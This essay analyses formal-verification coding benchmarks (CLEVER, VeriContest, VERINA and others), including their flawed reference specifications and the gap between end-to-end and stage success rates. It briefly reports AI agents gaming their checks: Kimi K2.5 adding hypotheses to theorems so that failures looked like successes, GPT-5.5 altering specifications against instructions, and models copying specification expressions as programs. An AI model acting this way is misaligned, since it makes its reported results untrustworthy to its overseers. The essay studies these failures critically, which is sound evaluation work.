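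Even if the 134 programs passed the tests, that would be weak evidence that they were correct. The prompt for step 3 includes the tests and an instruction to pass them, so CLEVER still uses tests as hints. The model could also keep retrying until a program passed, and many problems have only one or two tests.

### Should a correct program without a proof count?

CLEVER can be criticized because, like AlgoVeri, it counts a correct program without a proof as a failure. In 2023, GPT-4 passed the much larger HumanEval+ test suites on 76.2% of the original HumanEval problems. It wrote those programs in Python, which models know better than Lean, but a score of 1 in 161 on CLEVER is hard to explain by poor programming alone.

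COPRA's results support the complaint. Claude 3.7 had 105 compiled programs both with and without COPRA, and GPT-4o had 110. COPRA doesn't write programs, so these were probably the same ones. With COPRA, the number of programs with a proof rose from 3 to 14 for Claude and from 1 to 6 for GPT-4o. If the programs were the same, at least 11 of Claude's were correct but had counted as failures because few-shot prompting didn't find the proofs.

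In an extreme case, nobody may know how to prove a program correct. One problem is to find the $n$-th Fibonacci number that is prime. The natural program goes through the Fibonacci numbers and counts the primes until it reaches the $n$-th. Proving that it always stops requires knowing that there are infinitely many such primes, and Thakur and colleagues point out that no proof of this was known when they built the benchmark. A model could write the program a good programmer would write, pass any test that finishes, and still fail the problem.

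The main reply is that CLEVER is meant to measure whether a model can deliver a certified program, so it combines coding and proving on purpose. A program that is probably correct isn't enough for someone who needs a guarantee, whatever the reason for the missing proof. I think this is a good defence of the end-to-end score, as long as nobody reads 1 in 161 as a measure of how well models write code.

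Thakur and colleagues also report each stage separately, but this is a weaker defense of their scoring because "compiled" is ambiguous. The stage rates show where each system failed, but they don't separate programs that only type-check from programs that also give the right answers on examples. A reader needs that distinction to tell weak coding from weak proving. The paper could have excluded tests from the success criterion and still included their results in the table.

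Tests could also have checked the references. For example, the list [3] with $w = 5$ would check the four conditions of problem 72.

But making the tests compulsory would also have caused problems, because some of the tests in the *CLEVER* dataset are wrong. For a function that removes the vowels from a string, the Lean tests give "catac" as the expected output for "cat". A correct program returns "ct" and would fail these tests, which someone evidently copied from a problem about palindromes. For the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, one list of tests gives 4950 and another gives the correct answer, 5050. When a proved program fails a test, a person has to check the program, the reference and the test to find out which is wrong.

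## How much of CLEVER's low score came from the benchmark?

Flaws in the benchmark accounted for very little of the low score on CLEVER in 2025 and most of it in 2026, judging by an audit in which Sosso and colleagues ran three newer AI agents on all 161 problems. They found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong. Four problems were infeasible because of other fixed parts of the benchmark, and 13 had descriptions with a second defensible reading that the reference didn't match. Problems 32 and 39 each belong to two of these groups, so the audit found something wrong with 95 of the 161 problems.

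Problem 53, the only one that any system solved in 2025, is among the 66 with no known fault. The 2025 systems therefore failed on the other 65. If they had solved the remaining 95 problems at the same rate, they would have solved two or three problems in all.

The 59 problems that the best system solved in 2026 also all belong to the 66. It failed on 102 problems, and the audit found something wrong with 95 of those. (This flatters the system a little, because a problem joined the group of 13 only if that system never matched its reference.)

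### How the audit worked

The three agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, in the open-source OpenHands. Each could edit a Lean file, read Lean's error messages and search Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. A fresh agent made one attempt at each of CLEVER's four steps. Each attempt was limited to one hour, or four for Kimi, which ran on a slower local cluster.

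Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits made failed attempts look like successes, so Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text.

The models wrote specifications under three prompts. The simple prompt gave only the description. The guided prompt added test cases and guidelines that Claude had drafted after analysing its own first run. The third prompt, used only with Claude on the 105 problems it had not matched under the guided prompt, asked for several specifications at once, to cover every reading the description allowed.

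After each attempt, the agent reported that it had succeeded, that it had failed, or that an error made the task impossible. It had to support any claim of impossibility with an argument or a counterexample. When comparing its specification with the reference, it could also report that the two were different but equally defensible.

Sosso and colleagues merged Claude's three runs into one verdict per problem and inspected Claude's answers by hand. If any run found an error in the reference, the problem counted as flawed. That rule could produce false alarms, but Claude flagged 73 of the 81 flawed problems in at least two runs. (The 81st is problem 160, where the fault is in a helper function.)

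GPT-5.4 and Kimi had no influence on these verdicts, and between them they flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 cases. GPT-5.4 also flagged 8 references that are sound according to the merged verdicts.

The CLEVER team then reviewed every finding and accepted them all. This is good evidence that the findings are correct, since the team had no incentive to admit errors that weren't there and could check the argument for each one. But they reviewed only the problems the audit flagged, so some of the other 66 may have faults too.

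It can also be hard to tell a wrong reference from an unusual one. Problem 27 asks for a string with upper and lower case swapped. Its reference requires each letter to have the opposite case from the original but doesn't require the letters themselves to match, so it allows "xQQQQ" for "Hello". The audit lists this among the 80 errors, yet elsewhere describes the same reading as uncommon but defensible.

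### "And" instead of "if"

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 have a mistake in how the author expressed the condition in Lean, and 34 get the meaning wrong (two do both). The most common mistake, in 15 references, is a misplaced "and". Problem 49 asks for the remainder when $2^n$ is divided by $p$, which makes sense only if $p$ is positive. Its reference has roughly this form, where $Q$ stands for the condition on the result:

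$$\forall n, p:\; p > 0 \,\land\, Q(n, p, f(n,p))$$

It should have been:

$$\forall n, p:\; p > 0 \,\Rightarrow\, Q(n, p, f(n,p))$$

The first version, which is the reference, requires $p > 0$ to be true for every $p$. This fails when $p$ is 0, so no program can satisfy the reference, even one that is right for every positive $p$. The second version makes $p > 0$ a precondition, so the program may return anything when $p$ is 0.

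Another 12 references have missing parentheses. Lean parses `A ∧ B → C` as `(A ∧ B) → C`. If the author meant `A ∧ (B → C)`, a program that violates `A` satisfies the condition anyway, because an implication with a false left side is true. In problem 93, which asks for an encoded message, a program that returns the message unchanged satisfies the condition because of such a mistake.

The errors of meaning are easier to spot. For example, the reference for problem 89 shifts letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption instead of encryption. The one for problem 94 picks the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

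Two of the four infeasible problems depend on questions that were open at the time of the audit. One concerns prime Fibonacci numbers. The other, problem 123, in effect needs a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ by $3n + 1$ always leads to 1. In problem 160, the faulty helper can't handle division by zero.

Problem 32 requires a rational root of a polynomial, but $x^3 + 2$ has no rational root. Whether this makes the problem infeasible is debatable, because the reference printed in *CLEVER* requires only that the polynomial's value at the answer be within a millionth of zero, and some rational number always satisfies that. Claude's specifications all required an exact root, as the description seems to.

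### Valid and accepted specifications

Sosso and colleagues call a specification *accepted* if Lean accepts a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, as CLEVER's rule requires. They call it *valid* if it is a defensible reading of the description, whether or not it matches the reference.

Problem 30, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. Claude's specification required them to stay in their original order, while the reference specification allows any order. Both are reasonable, but they aren't equivalent, so Claude's wasn't accepted.

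Over all its runs, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but an accepted one for only 67. With the guided prompt, it wrote more valid specifications than with the simple prompt (157 compared with 147) but slightly fewer accepted ones (56 compared with 59). Trying many readings of a problem, as Claude did with the third prompt, didn't help much either. It wrote 290 specifications for the 105 problems where it used that prompt, and 15 of them, on 11 problems, matched the reference.

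The success rates depend on which kind of specification counts and on which problems are in the denominator:

| What counts as success | Problems counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted specification, and program proved against the reference (CLEVER's rule) | All 161 | 59 (36.6%) | 56 (34.8%) | 35 (21.7%) |
| The same | 78 feasible, with a sound reference | 59 (75.6%) | 55 (70.5%) | 35 (44.9%) |
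| Program proved against the reference | The same 78 | 70 (89.7%) | 72 (92.3%) | 53 (67.9%) |
| Valid specification, and program proved against it | 157 feasible | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

The second row omits one of GPT-5.4's 56 successes because the reference specification for that problem is flawed. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in its own specification, so the two were equivalent.

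The last row includes 79 problems with flawed references, since the reference no longer affects the score. But this makes the 96.2% a weaker kind of result than the 36.6%. Lean checked that each program meets the model's own specification, but another copy of the same model judged whether that specification fits the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements, while the CLEVER team reviewed only the findings about their benchmark. A specification that is too weak also makes the program easier to prove correct, so mistakes in these judgements probably raise the score.

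The 96.2% also counts a problem as a success if either of two runs succeeded. With the guided prompt alone, Claude succeeded on 145 of the 157 problems, or 92.4%. The 59 under CLEVER's rule similarly includes specifications from all three prompts, and would be 55 without the third.

I put most weight on the third row. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model's specification, and it shows that the two strongest agents can write about nine in ten of these programs and prove them correct when the reference is sound. It doesn't measure whether they can write the specification. HumanEval's functions are small and familiar, and a newer Claude model often wrote inadequate specifications for the real software issues in SWE-Proof.

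### From 1 to 59

The flawed references were in the benchmark in both years, so they can't explain the rise. The models, the tools and the time limit all changed, and no experiment completely separates their effects.

Newer models helped. Sosso and colleagues ran the older GPT-5.1 on a random sample of 16 problems, with the same tools and prompts as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 proof attempts, compared with 52 for GPT-5.4.

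Better tools probably helped too, as COPRA did in 2025. In an earlier study by the auditors, Claude with Lean tools completed 31 of 32 proofs for sound CLEVER problems, while Kimina-Prover, which wrote each proof in one go without Lean's feedback, completed 7. The models differed as well as the tools, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

The 2025 systems had ten minutes for all four steps. In the audit, the median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5.4, and writing a specification or program took about a minute and a half. Two proofs and two writing steps would take about 15 minutes, so the old limit would have stopped many runs. It would have prevented fewer successes than that suggests, because failed attempts used the most tokens and probably took longest.

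The newer models may also have seen CLEVER in training, because it has been public since February 2025. Remembering a reference would help a model write a matching specification. Models had much less to remember for the proofs, because the benchmark includes complete correctness proofs for only 4 problems and no equivalence proofs. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, still flagged 7 of the 9 flawed references in the sample and no others, so memorization probably doesn't explain the audit's findings.

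The rise from 1 to 59 is therefore evidence that 2026 agents, with their tools and an hour per step, are much better at this task than 2025 systems were in ten minutes. Separating the effect of better models from that of the tools and extra time would require runs that nobody has reported, such as Claude 3.7 with the new tools or Opus 4.6 under the old rules.

### When two impossible specifications match

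CLEVER's equivalence theorem holds trivially when no program satisfies either specification, because it requires only that the same programs satisfy both. No program can satisfy a reference specification if even one input has no valid output. In problem 49, $p = 0$ is such an input, so a model could submit the specification `False`, which no program satisfies, and prove it equivalent to the reference. The specification would be accepted even though it contains nothing about powers or remainders.

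Claude proved two equivalences of this trivial kind, on problems 67 and 160. They inflate the count of accepted specifications but not the end-to-end score, because no program can satisfy the reference specification in the last step.

Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to compare the reference $\psi^*$ and the model's specification $\psi$ input by input:

$$\forall f, x:\; \psi^*(f, x) \Leftrightarrow \psi(f, x)$$

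The specification `False` would now fail on problem 49, because for $p = 5$ some programs satisfy the reference and none satisfies `False`. But this version can also reject a specification that is equivalent to the reference. In a worked example from *CLEVER*'s prompts, the reference for the absolute value requires, among other things, that $f(-x) = f(x)$. Taken over all inputs, this reference is equivalent to $f(x) = |x|$. However, a program that returns 3 for the input 3 and 5 for the input -3 satisfies $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 3$ and violates the reference there. The input-by-input theorem is therefore false, even though the two specifications accept exactly the same programs.

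The other repair is to require each specification to come with a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. This closes the loophole without rejecting the absolute-value pair. It would also have exposed the impossible references before release, though it would have required writing many more proofs. It wouldn't expose references that are too weak. One of the four problems that came with a complete proof is number 72, the palindrome problem whose reference accepts a program that always returns false.

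### What tests caught and what they missed

In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) tested the references for faults. For each test that came with a problem, their software checked whether the input satisfies the precondition, whether the expected output satisfies the postcondition, and whether any other output does too. For the last check, it tried random outputs and small changes to the expected one, such as flipping true to false or deleting a list element.

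This flagged 18 CLEVER problems. In 16 the reference seemed too weak, and in one it seemed wrong. The remaining problem, rolling maximum, was flagged for its faulty sample program.

Of the 17 flags on references, 14 fall on problems that the audit also judged flawed. The table compares this with GPT-5.4, whose flags didn't influence the audit's verdicts:

| Check | Flawed problems found (of 81) | References flagged on other problems |
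|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' tests | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 tries to prove a program against the reference | 41 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 compares its own specification with the reference (two runs) | 72 | 8 |

Trying to prove a program correct misses many faults in the reference because the model is given the reference and can write a program to fit it. Claude proved programs against 34 of the 81 flawed problems. It did so more often for faults that made the reference weaker (13 of 17) than for other faults (21 of 64). Comparing two separately written specifications works better because they are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

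The tests were limited by the inputs that came with the benchmark. On problem 49, they indicated that the reference allows more than one answer for an ordinary input, while the audit found that it allows none for $p = 0$. Both findings can be true because they concern different inputs. Random testing also works poorly on conditions that Lean can't easily evaluate, and CLEVER's references are non-computable by design. This may be why the tests didn't flag problem 72, where any test with the expected output "true" should reveal the fault.

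Checking for a single correct output can also raise false alarms. Two of the three extra flags are on problem 30 and a similar problem, whose references leave the order of a list unspecified, either deliberately or by accident. A test can show that a reference allows several outputs, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

Tests are much faster and cheaper, however. Feng and colleagues checked all of CLEVER and VERINA within a day on one laptop, without a language model. Testing found 13 faulty references in VERINA in 9 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for equivalence proofs. In the audit, Claude's proof attempts cost $2.26 each on average, so one attempt for each of CLEVER's 161 problems would cost about $360. Running the tests first and then having agents compare specifications, much as Sosso and colleagues recommend, would catch the errors that tests can find before any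 money is spent on agents.

Faulty references were much less common in VERINA, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, than in CLEVER. Tests and equivalence proofs together revealed 16 faulty references out of 189, and 150 of the specifications that Feng and colleagues' system wrote were provably equivalent to the reference. VERINA keeps the precondition and postcondition separate, which may prevent some mistakes in using "and" and "if" to combine them.

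The VERINA team has fixed 15 of those 16 faults. The CLEVER team is adding the audit's corrections to its next release, which doesn't seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. Newer results on CLEVER mostly cover only part of the task. For example, Sosso and colleagues cite a system, Goedel-Code-Prover, that proved 54.0% of programs correct when given programs that people had already checked. Scores on the repaired version won't be directly comparable with either the 1 or the 59, because about half of the references will be different.

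## Why are end-to-end rates so far below test pass rates?

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large drop to CLEVER's and shows more clearly which stages cause it. It tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust and measured each stage separately. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote programs that passed every test on 97.51% of the problems, but it solved 6.76% when it also had to write the specification and the proof.

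### Four rates for one model

Each VeriContest problem comes with a description, a reference specification that experts have checked, a program that the contest site accepted, and a proof for Verus. This let Xie and colleagues test one stage at a time and supply the rest. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each task:

| Task | What the model receives | Success requires | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Description | Passing all tests (about 246 per problem) | 97.51% |
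| Specification | Description | Matching the reference specification | 57.16% |
| Proof | Reference specification and correct code | Acceptance by Verus | 13.82% |
| End to end | Description | All three, on the same problem | 6.76% |

CLEVER requires proofs instead of tests, while VeriContest requires both. In CLEVER, the model must prove that its program meets the reference specification. In VeriContest, the model proves that its program meets a specification it wrote itself, so the benchmark also compares that specification with the reference, partly by running the model's specification on correct and incorrect outputs.

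Keeping the tests probably lowered GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate only slightly, because its programs nearly always passed them. But the tests also check speed, with a limit of one second each. Timeouts were negligible when models worked from the description alone. When they also received the reference specification, GPT-5.5 timed out on 24 problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 42. Xie and colleagues think the models were turning conditions such as "for all" directly into code instead of finding an efficient algorithm. Many of AxDafny's verified programs were too slow for a similar reason.

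Many of the failures behind the 13.82% had little to do with the proof. GPT-5.5's most common mistake at this stage was invalid syntax. In another 36.0% of its failures, it changed the specification or the code, against the prompt's instructions. Syntax errors were at least as common, so Verus rejected a well-formed and unaltered answer in at most 28% of the failures. Syntax errors also caused 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures at writing specifications. Models are trained on a great deal of Rust but much less Verus.

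GPT-5.5 succeeded more often when it could revise its proofs using Verus's error messages. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate was 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten, compared with 20.5% for ten independent attempts without feedback.

### Multiplying the stage rates

Suppose a task has $n$ stages with success rates $r_1, \dots, r_n$, all measured on the same answers. The end-to-end rate $J$ must lie between two limits:

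$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\leq\; J \;\leq\; \min_i r_i$$

The upper limit holds because a problem that succeeds at every stage also succeeds at the hardest one. The lower limit comes from the worst case, in which no two stages fail on the same problem. Stage $i$ fails on a share $1 - r_i$ of the problems, so the failed shares add up to $n - \sum r_i$, and only the remaining problems succeed at every stage.

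For GPT-5.5, the limits are 0% and 13.82%, which is a wide range. If the stages succeed independently of each other, we can be more precise, because the end-to-end rate is then the product of the stage rates:

$$0.9751 \times 0.5716 \times 0.1382 \approx 0.077$$

This predicts 7.7%, compared with the 6.76% that Xie and colleagues observed. The specification stage reduces the predicted rate from 97.5% to 55.7%, and the proof stage reduces it from there to 7.7%. The table does the same calculation for all ten models:

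| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | Product | Observed end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 22.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
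| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 9.7% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Nine of the ten models did better end to end than the product of their separate rates predicts. GPT-5.5 is the exception, but its 95% confidence interval (5.3% to 8.3%) includes the predicted 7.7%. So there is no sign of an extra loss from having to do everything at once, and multiplying the low separate rates is enough to explain the low end-to-end rates.

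One reason the other nine score above the product may be that some problems are easy at every stage, so successes at different stages fall on the same problems more often than chance would predict. The benchmark's difficulty ratings don't capture this. Multiplying the rates within each of its six difficulty groups and adding up the results predicts 7.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as before.

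This calculation is imperfect because Xie and colleagues measured the proof rate with correct code and a correct specification supplied, while in the end-to-end task a model has to prove things about its own code. That can make the proof easier if the model writes the program in a form that is simple to verify, as with the recursive version of `largest`, or harder if the code is convoluted. The 13.82% therefore isn't a strict upper limit on what GPT-5.5 could achieve end to end.

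The code rate has a similar problem, because the 97.51% is for code written without a specification. When GPT-5.5 received the reference specification along with the description, only 84.49% of its programs passed. A common mistake was using number types that Verus allows only in specifications and proofs. With this lower code rate, the product is 6.7% for GPT-5.5 and 2.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. With either code rate, the product is within about a point of the observed rate for both models.

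### Did CLEVER's two halves succeed on different problems?

Thakur and colleagues explained CLEVER's low end-to-end scores by saying that the problems with easy specifications tend not to be the ones with easy programs. If so, a model should succeed at both parts of a problem less often than if the two successes were independent.

Claude 3.7 with COPRA, which proved the most programs in 2025, had 2 proved specifications and 14 proved programs. If the two were independent, the expected number of problems with both would be

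$$\frac{2 \times 14}{161} \approx 0.17$$

The observed overlap was one problem, which is more than chance predicts. This is weak evidence that the stages tend to succeed on the same problems, because the shared problem was adding two integers, which is easy at every stage. The counts were too small to show a mismatch, since there was an 83% chance of no overlap even if the stages were unconnected.

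The 2026 audit provides a better test. Over all its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference specification on 67 problems and proved programs correct on 104. By chance alone, about 43 problems would be in both groups, but 59 were. Some of this overlap comes from the faulty references, which can spoil both halves of the same problem. Still, neither year's results support the mismatch explanation.

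### VERINA's scores since 2025

VERINA, the set of 189 Lean tasks, also combines tests with proofs in its end-to-end score. In 2025, Ye and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 one attempt at each stage. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%. It got both right on 41.2%, slightly more than the 38.0% expected if the two were independent. But it found only 4.9% of the proofs when given the code and specification, and it solved 3.2% of the tasks end to end.

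Later scores on VERINA are much higher, but they mostly measure an easier task. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 96.8% for Aristotle, the company's theorem prover. Aristotle received each task's program and specification and had to prove the program correct or show that it wasn't. It proved 160 of the 189 programs correct and showed that 23 weren't. One of the 23 is meant to return the $k$ most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with $k = 2$, where 4 and 1 both appear twice and the postcondition handles the tie badly.

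A disproof like this helps the benchmark's makers by showing that a supplied program and specification disagree, but it doesn't give a user a verified program. Aristotle's score is 84.7% when only proofs are counted.

Goedel-Code-Prover, which scored 54.0% on CLEVER, was also given VERINA's programs and specifications. It is a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It breaks a theorem into simpler lemmas and then tries to prove each one. Before trying to prove a lemma, it tests the lemma on random inputs, and if it finds a counterexample it discards the whole set of lemmas (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Goedel-Code-Prover*). On VERINA, this happened in 46.4% of runs. The system proved 68.8% of the tasks and disproved another 23 tasks, which its score leaves out.

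WybeCoder's best score of 74.1%, with Claude Opus 4.5, includes disproofs. Gloeckle and colleagues gave it only the specification, so it had to write the program as well as the proof. It could disprove a task only by showing that no program at all could satisfy the specification, and it did so for 12 tasks. The three scores look different when we calculate them in the same way:

| System | What it writes | Proved | Disproved | Proofs only | Proofs and disproofs |
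|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Proof | 160 | 23 | 84.7% | 96.8% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Proof | 130 | 23 | 68.8% | 81.0% |
| WybeCoder | Code and proof | 128 | 12 | 67.7% | 74.1% |

WybeCoder's published score is higher than Goedel-Code-Prover's, but the two scores use different measures. When both systems are scored on the same measure, WybeCoder scores lower, whichever of the two measures is used. WybeCoder had a harder task, so its lower score doesn't make it the weaker system.

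More recently, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, resolved all 189 VERINA tasks by proof or disproof. Their system, EasyProver, runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 on parts of a proof at once, without additional training. If they used the same version of VERINA as Harmonic, between 160 and 166 of these results were proofs, because Aristotle had left only 6 tasks undecided. VERINA therefore has little room left to measure improvement in proving. None of these later scores measures whether a model can write the specification.

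### Programs that only wrap a function

An earlier version of WybeCoder scored too high by the project's own standard, which called for imperative programs that use loops and changing variables, as most real software does. The system it was built on also accepts ordinary Lean functions, so a model could wrap a ready-made function in a line or two instead of writing the loop.

Some of VERINA's specifications make it especially easy to copy the program from them. One task is to count the numbers in a list that are below a threshold. The specification contains an expression that computes this count, and requires the difference between the program's result and that expression to be 0. The model used the expression as its program, so the proof was trivial.

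Gloeckle and colleagues then changed the prompts and added a language model that rejects such wrappers. This stricter standard for what counts as a program lowered GPT-5's success rate from 75.1% to 51.9%. Lean had accepted the wrappers' proofs, and someone who only wants a correct function might be happy with one, but they are poor evidence that a model can write and verify a loop.

Gloeckle and colleagues raise the same concern about Harmonic's 96.8%, which they say may not reflect progress in writing code. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, was given the programs, so it couldn't have copied the specifications into them. But a proof may be easy if the supplied program closely resembles its specification, so the concern still applies indirectly.

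Their paper also compares tests and proofs directly on VERINA and on a revised version of CLEVER. On both benchmarks, as the number of calls to the model grows, the share of problems on which the system has passed the tests rises quickly and approaches 100%, while the share on which it has found a proof rises much more slowly. Since the system and the problems are the same, this is good evidence that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of proving rather than from bad programs. However, there are few tests, so some of the programs that pass may still be wrong.

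WybeCoder's best result on the revised CLEVER was 62.1%, without disproofs. Claude 3.7 with COPRA scored 8.7% on the original problems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gloeckle and colleagues rewrote the specifications and corrected some of the faulty ones.

The verification language also affects the score. *A benchmark for vericoding* sets the same kind of task as WybeCoder on a much larger scale, with over 12,000 tasks in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Zhao and colleagues point out that its results differ greatly between the three languages. A model's proof rate in one language is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

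### When proofs stop being the obstacle

VeriContest's proof stage was difficult only briefly. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write the proofs. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they used. Claude proved all 1,325 theorems generated from the 1,007 problems in their version of the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Claude could submit each proof up to 40 times, but 71% were accepted on the first submission.

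Even on its lowest effort setting, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest.

The translation could have weakened some of the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues checked 658 specifications by running them on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. They compared others with the originals and found no errors, but they describe reviewing only a sample of 40 from two groups that total 178 specifications.

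Another experiment avoids this problem because it used the original task in Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten rounds of feedback. The reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the Lean results, since no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

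(Readers may come across two sets of results for GPT-5.5 on VeriContest. Serbanuta and colleagues quote earlier figures of 92.18% for code, 48.31% for specifications, 13.95% for proofs and 5.29% end to end.)

Proving programs correct remains an unsolved problem in general. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder set of theorems from Rust programs translated into Lean, whose proofs must handle details such as numbers too large for their type and positions outside an array. Given 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The method used to build the set also generates some deliberately false statements, so a perfect score may not be possible.

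For problems like VeriContest's, though, better proofs would greatly raise the end-to-end rate. If a model had GPT-5.5's rates for code and specifications and could prove everything, the product of the stage rates would rise from 7.7% to 55.7%. Almost all of the remaining gap below the test pass rate would come from the specification stage.

Some of that gap might also be easy to close. Syntax errors caused 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications, and a model that can read error messages should be able to fix many of them. If all of these errors were fixed and the resulting specifications were correct, the specification rate would rise from 57% to 88%. This is an upper limit, because a specification with a syntax error may also have the wrong meaning. Serbanuta and colleagues tested only the proof stage, so their results don't provide a new end-to-end rate.

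### What happens when the model writes the specification

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (September 2026), Qian, Dong and colleagues measure the specification stage with newer models. They wrote a benchmark of 400 problems, divided equally between C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification and then a program, and a verifier checks the program against that specification. An automatic procedure also checks the specification against a list of requirements that people wrote for each problem. Scoring uses no tests, and success requires both an accepted program and a specification that covers the whole list.

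With one attempt and no repairs, the verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, averaged over four models, but only 44.1% were accepted and also had a specification that covered everything the problem asked for. So about 38% of the accepted programs had a specification that left out part of the problem.

The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on about 60% of the problems. When Qian and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the verifier accepted its programs 94% of the time. Most of its failures therefore came from having to write the specification. A supplied specification also gives the model more information about what to write, so bad specifications don't explain the whole difference.

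The stages also affect each other, which a product of separate rates can't capture. Qian and colleagues had the model list all the requirements before writing the specification. For Kimi K2.7 on the Rust problems, this increased the average share of requirements covered from 70% to 76%. But the number of accepted programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100, and complete successes fell from 57 to 43. A more complete specification gives the model more to prove, so improving one stage can make the final result worse.

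This was an extreme case. Averaged over all models and languages, the method raised the end-to-end rate from 44.1% to 45.6%. The rate reached 49.1% when the models could also use the verifier's error messages to repair their programs.

Models do even worse when they have to decide which properties of an existing program are worth proving. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, an agent receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version with theorems about it. All the Lean files from the best agent tested, Codex with GPT-5.4, compiled, compared with 12.5% in 2025. But only 23.7% of its theorems had a proof free of `sorry`, and it covered 10.2% of the theorems in the reference solutions.

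*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues) reports that none of three agents covered more than 11% of the reference theorems, even with feedback from Lean. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model judged the coverage. When the paper compared such a judge with five human raters, the correlation was 0.70. The agents are older than the models that proved all of VeriContest, but better proving alone wouldn't raise coverage much, because an agent can't prove a theorem it hasn't stated.

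## Can a program be verified and still be wrong?

A verified program can be wrong if its specification is too weak. Suppose someone specifies `largest` but keeps only the second half of the postcondition:

$$\forall x \in xs,\; x \leq m$$

This function satisfies it:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return sum(abs(x) for x in xs)
```

The proof is short because every element is at most its own absolute value, and adding the other absolute values cannot reduce the total. Yet the function returns 6 on [3, 1, 2], so a single test would catch the error.

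Models do leave out this kind of condition. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification that a model wrote for a function returning a shortest list from a collection. The specification requires the result to be as short as the shortest list but doesn't require it to be in the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allows [9].

A bad precondition can also allow a wrong program to be verified. The original buggy `largest` is right whenever the list contains a number that is 0 or greater, so adding that condition as a precondition makes the buggy function provable. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition. Such a specification is vacuous, and every program can be proved to meet it.

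(Many papers call specifications "sound" and "complete" instead, but they disagree on which is which. A specification that is too weak is unsound for Ye and colleagues and incomplete for Xie and colleagues.)

### A program that always returns 0

FVAPPS is a set of 4,715 Lean tasks that Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, made from programming puzzles. Each task asks for a function and for proofs of some theorems about it, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. In sample 23, a candidate wants everyone's vote at the lowest cost. Each voter has a price and a threshold. The candidate can pay the price, or get the vote for free once enough other people support the candidate to reach the threshold. The function has to satisfy four theorems:

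- The cost is at least 0.
- The cost is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If every threshold is 0, the cost is 0.
- For one voter with threshold 0 and price 5, the cost is 0.

A function that ignores its input and returns 0 satisfies all four, as *CLEVER* points out. The first theorem is true of any function here because the output is a natural number. The fourth is an ordinary test, but its correct answer happens to be 0. If the voter's threshold were 1, the candidate would have to pay 5, and that test alone would rule the function out.

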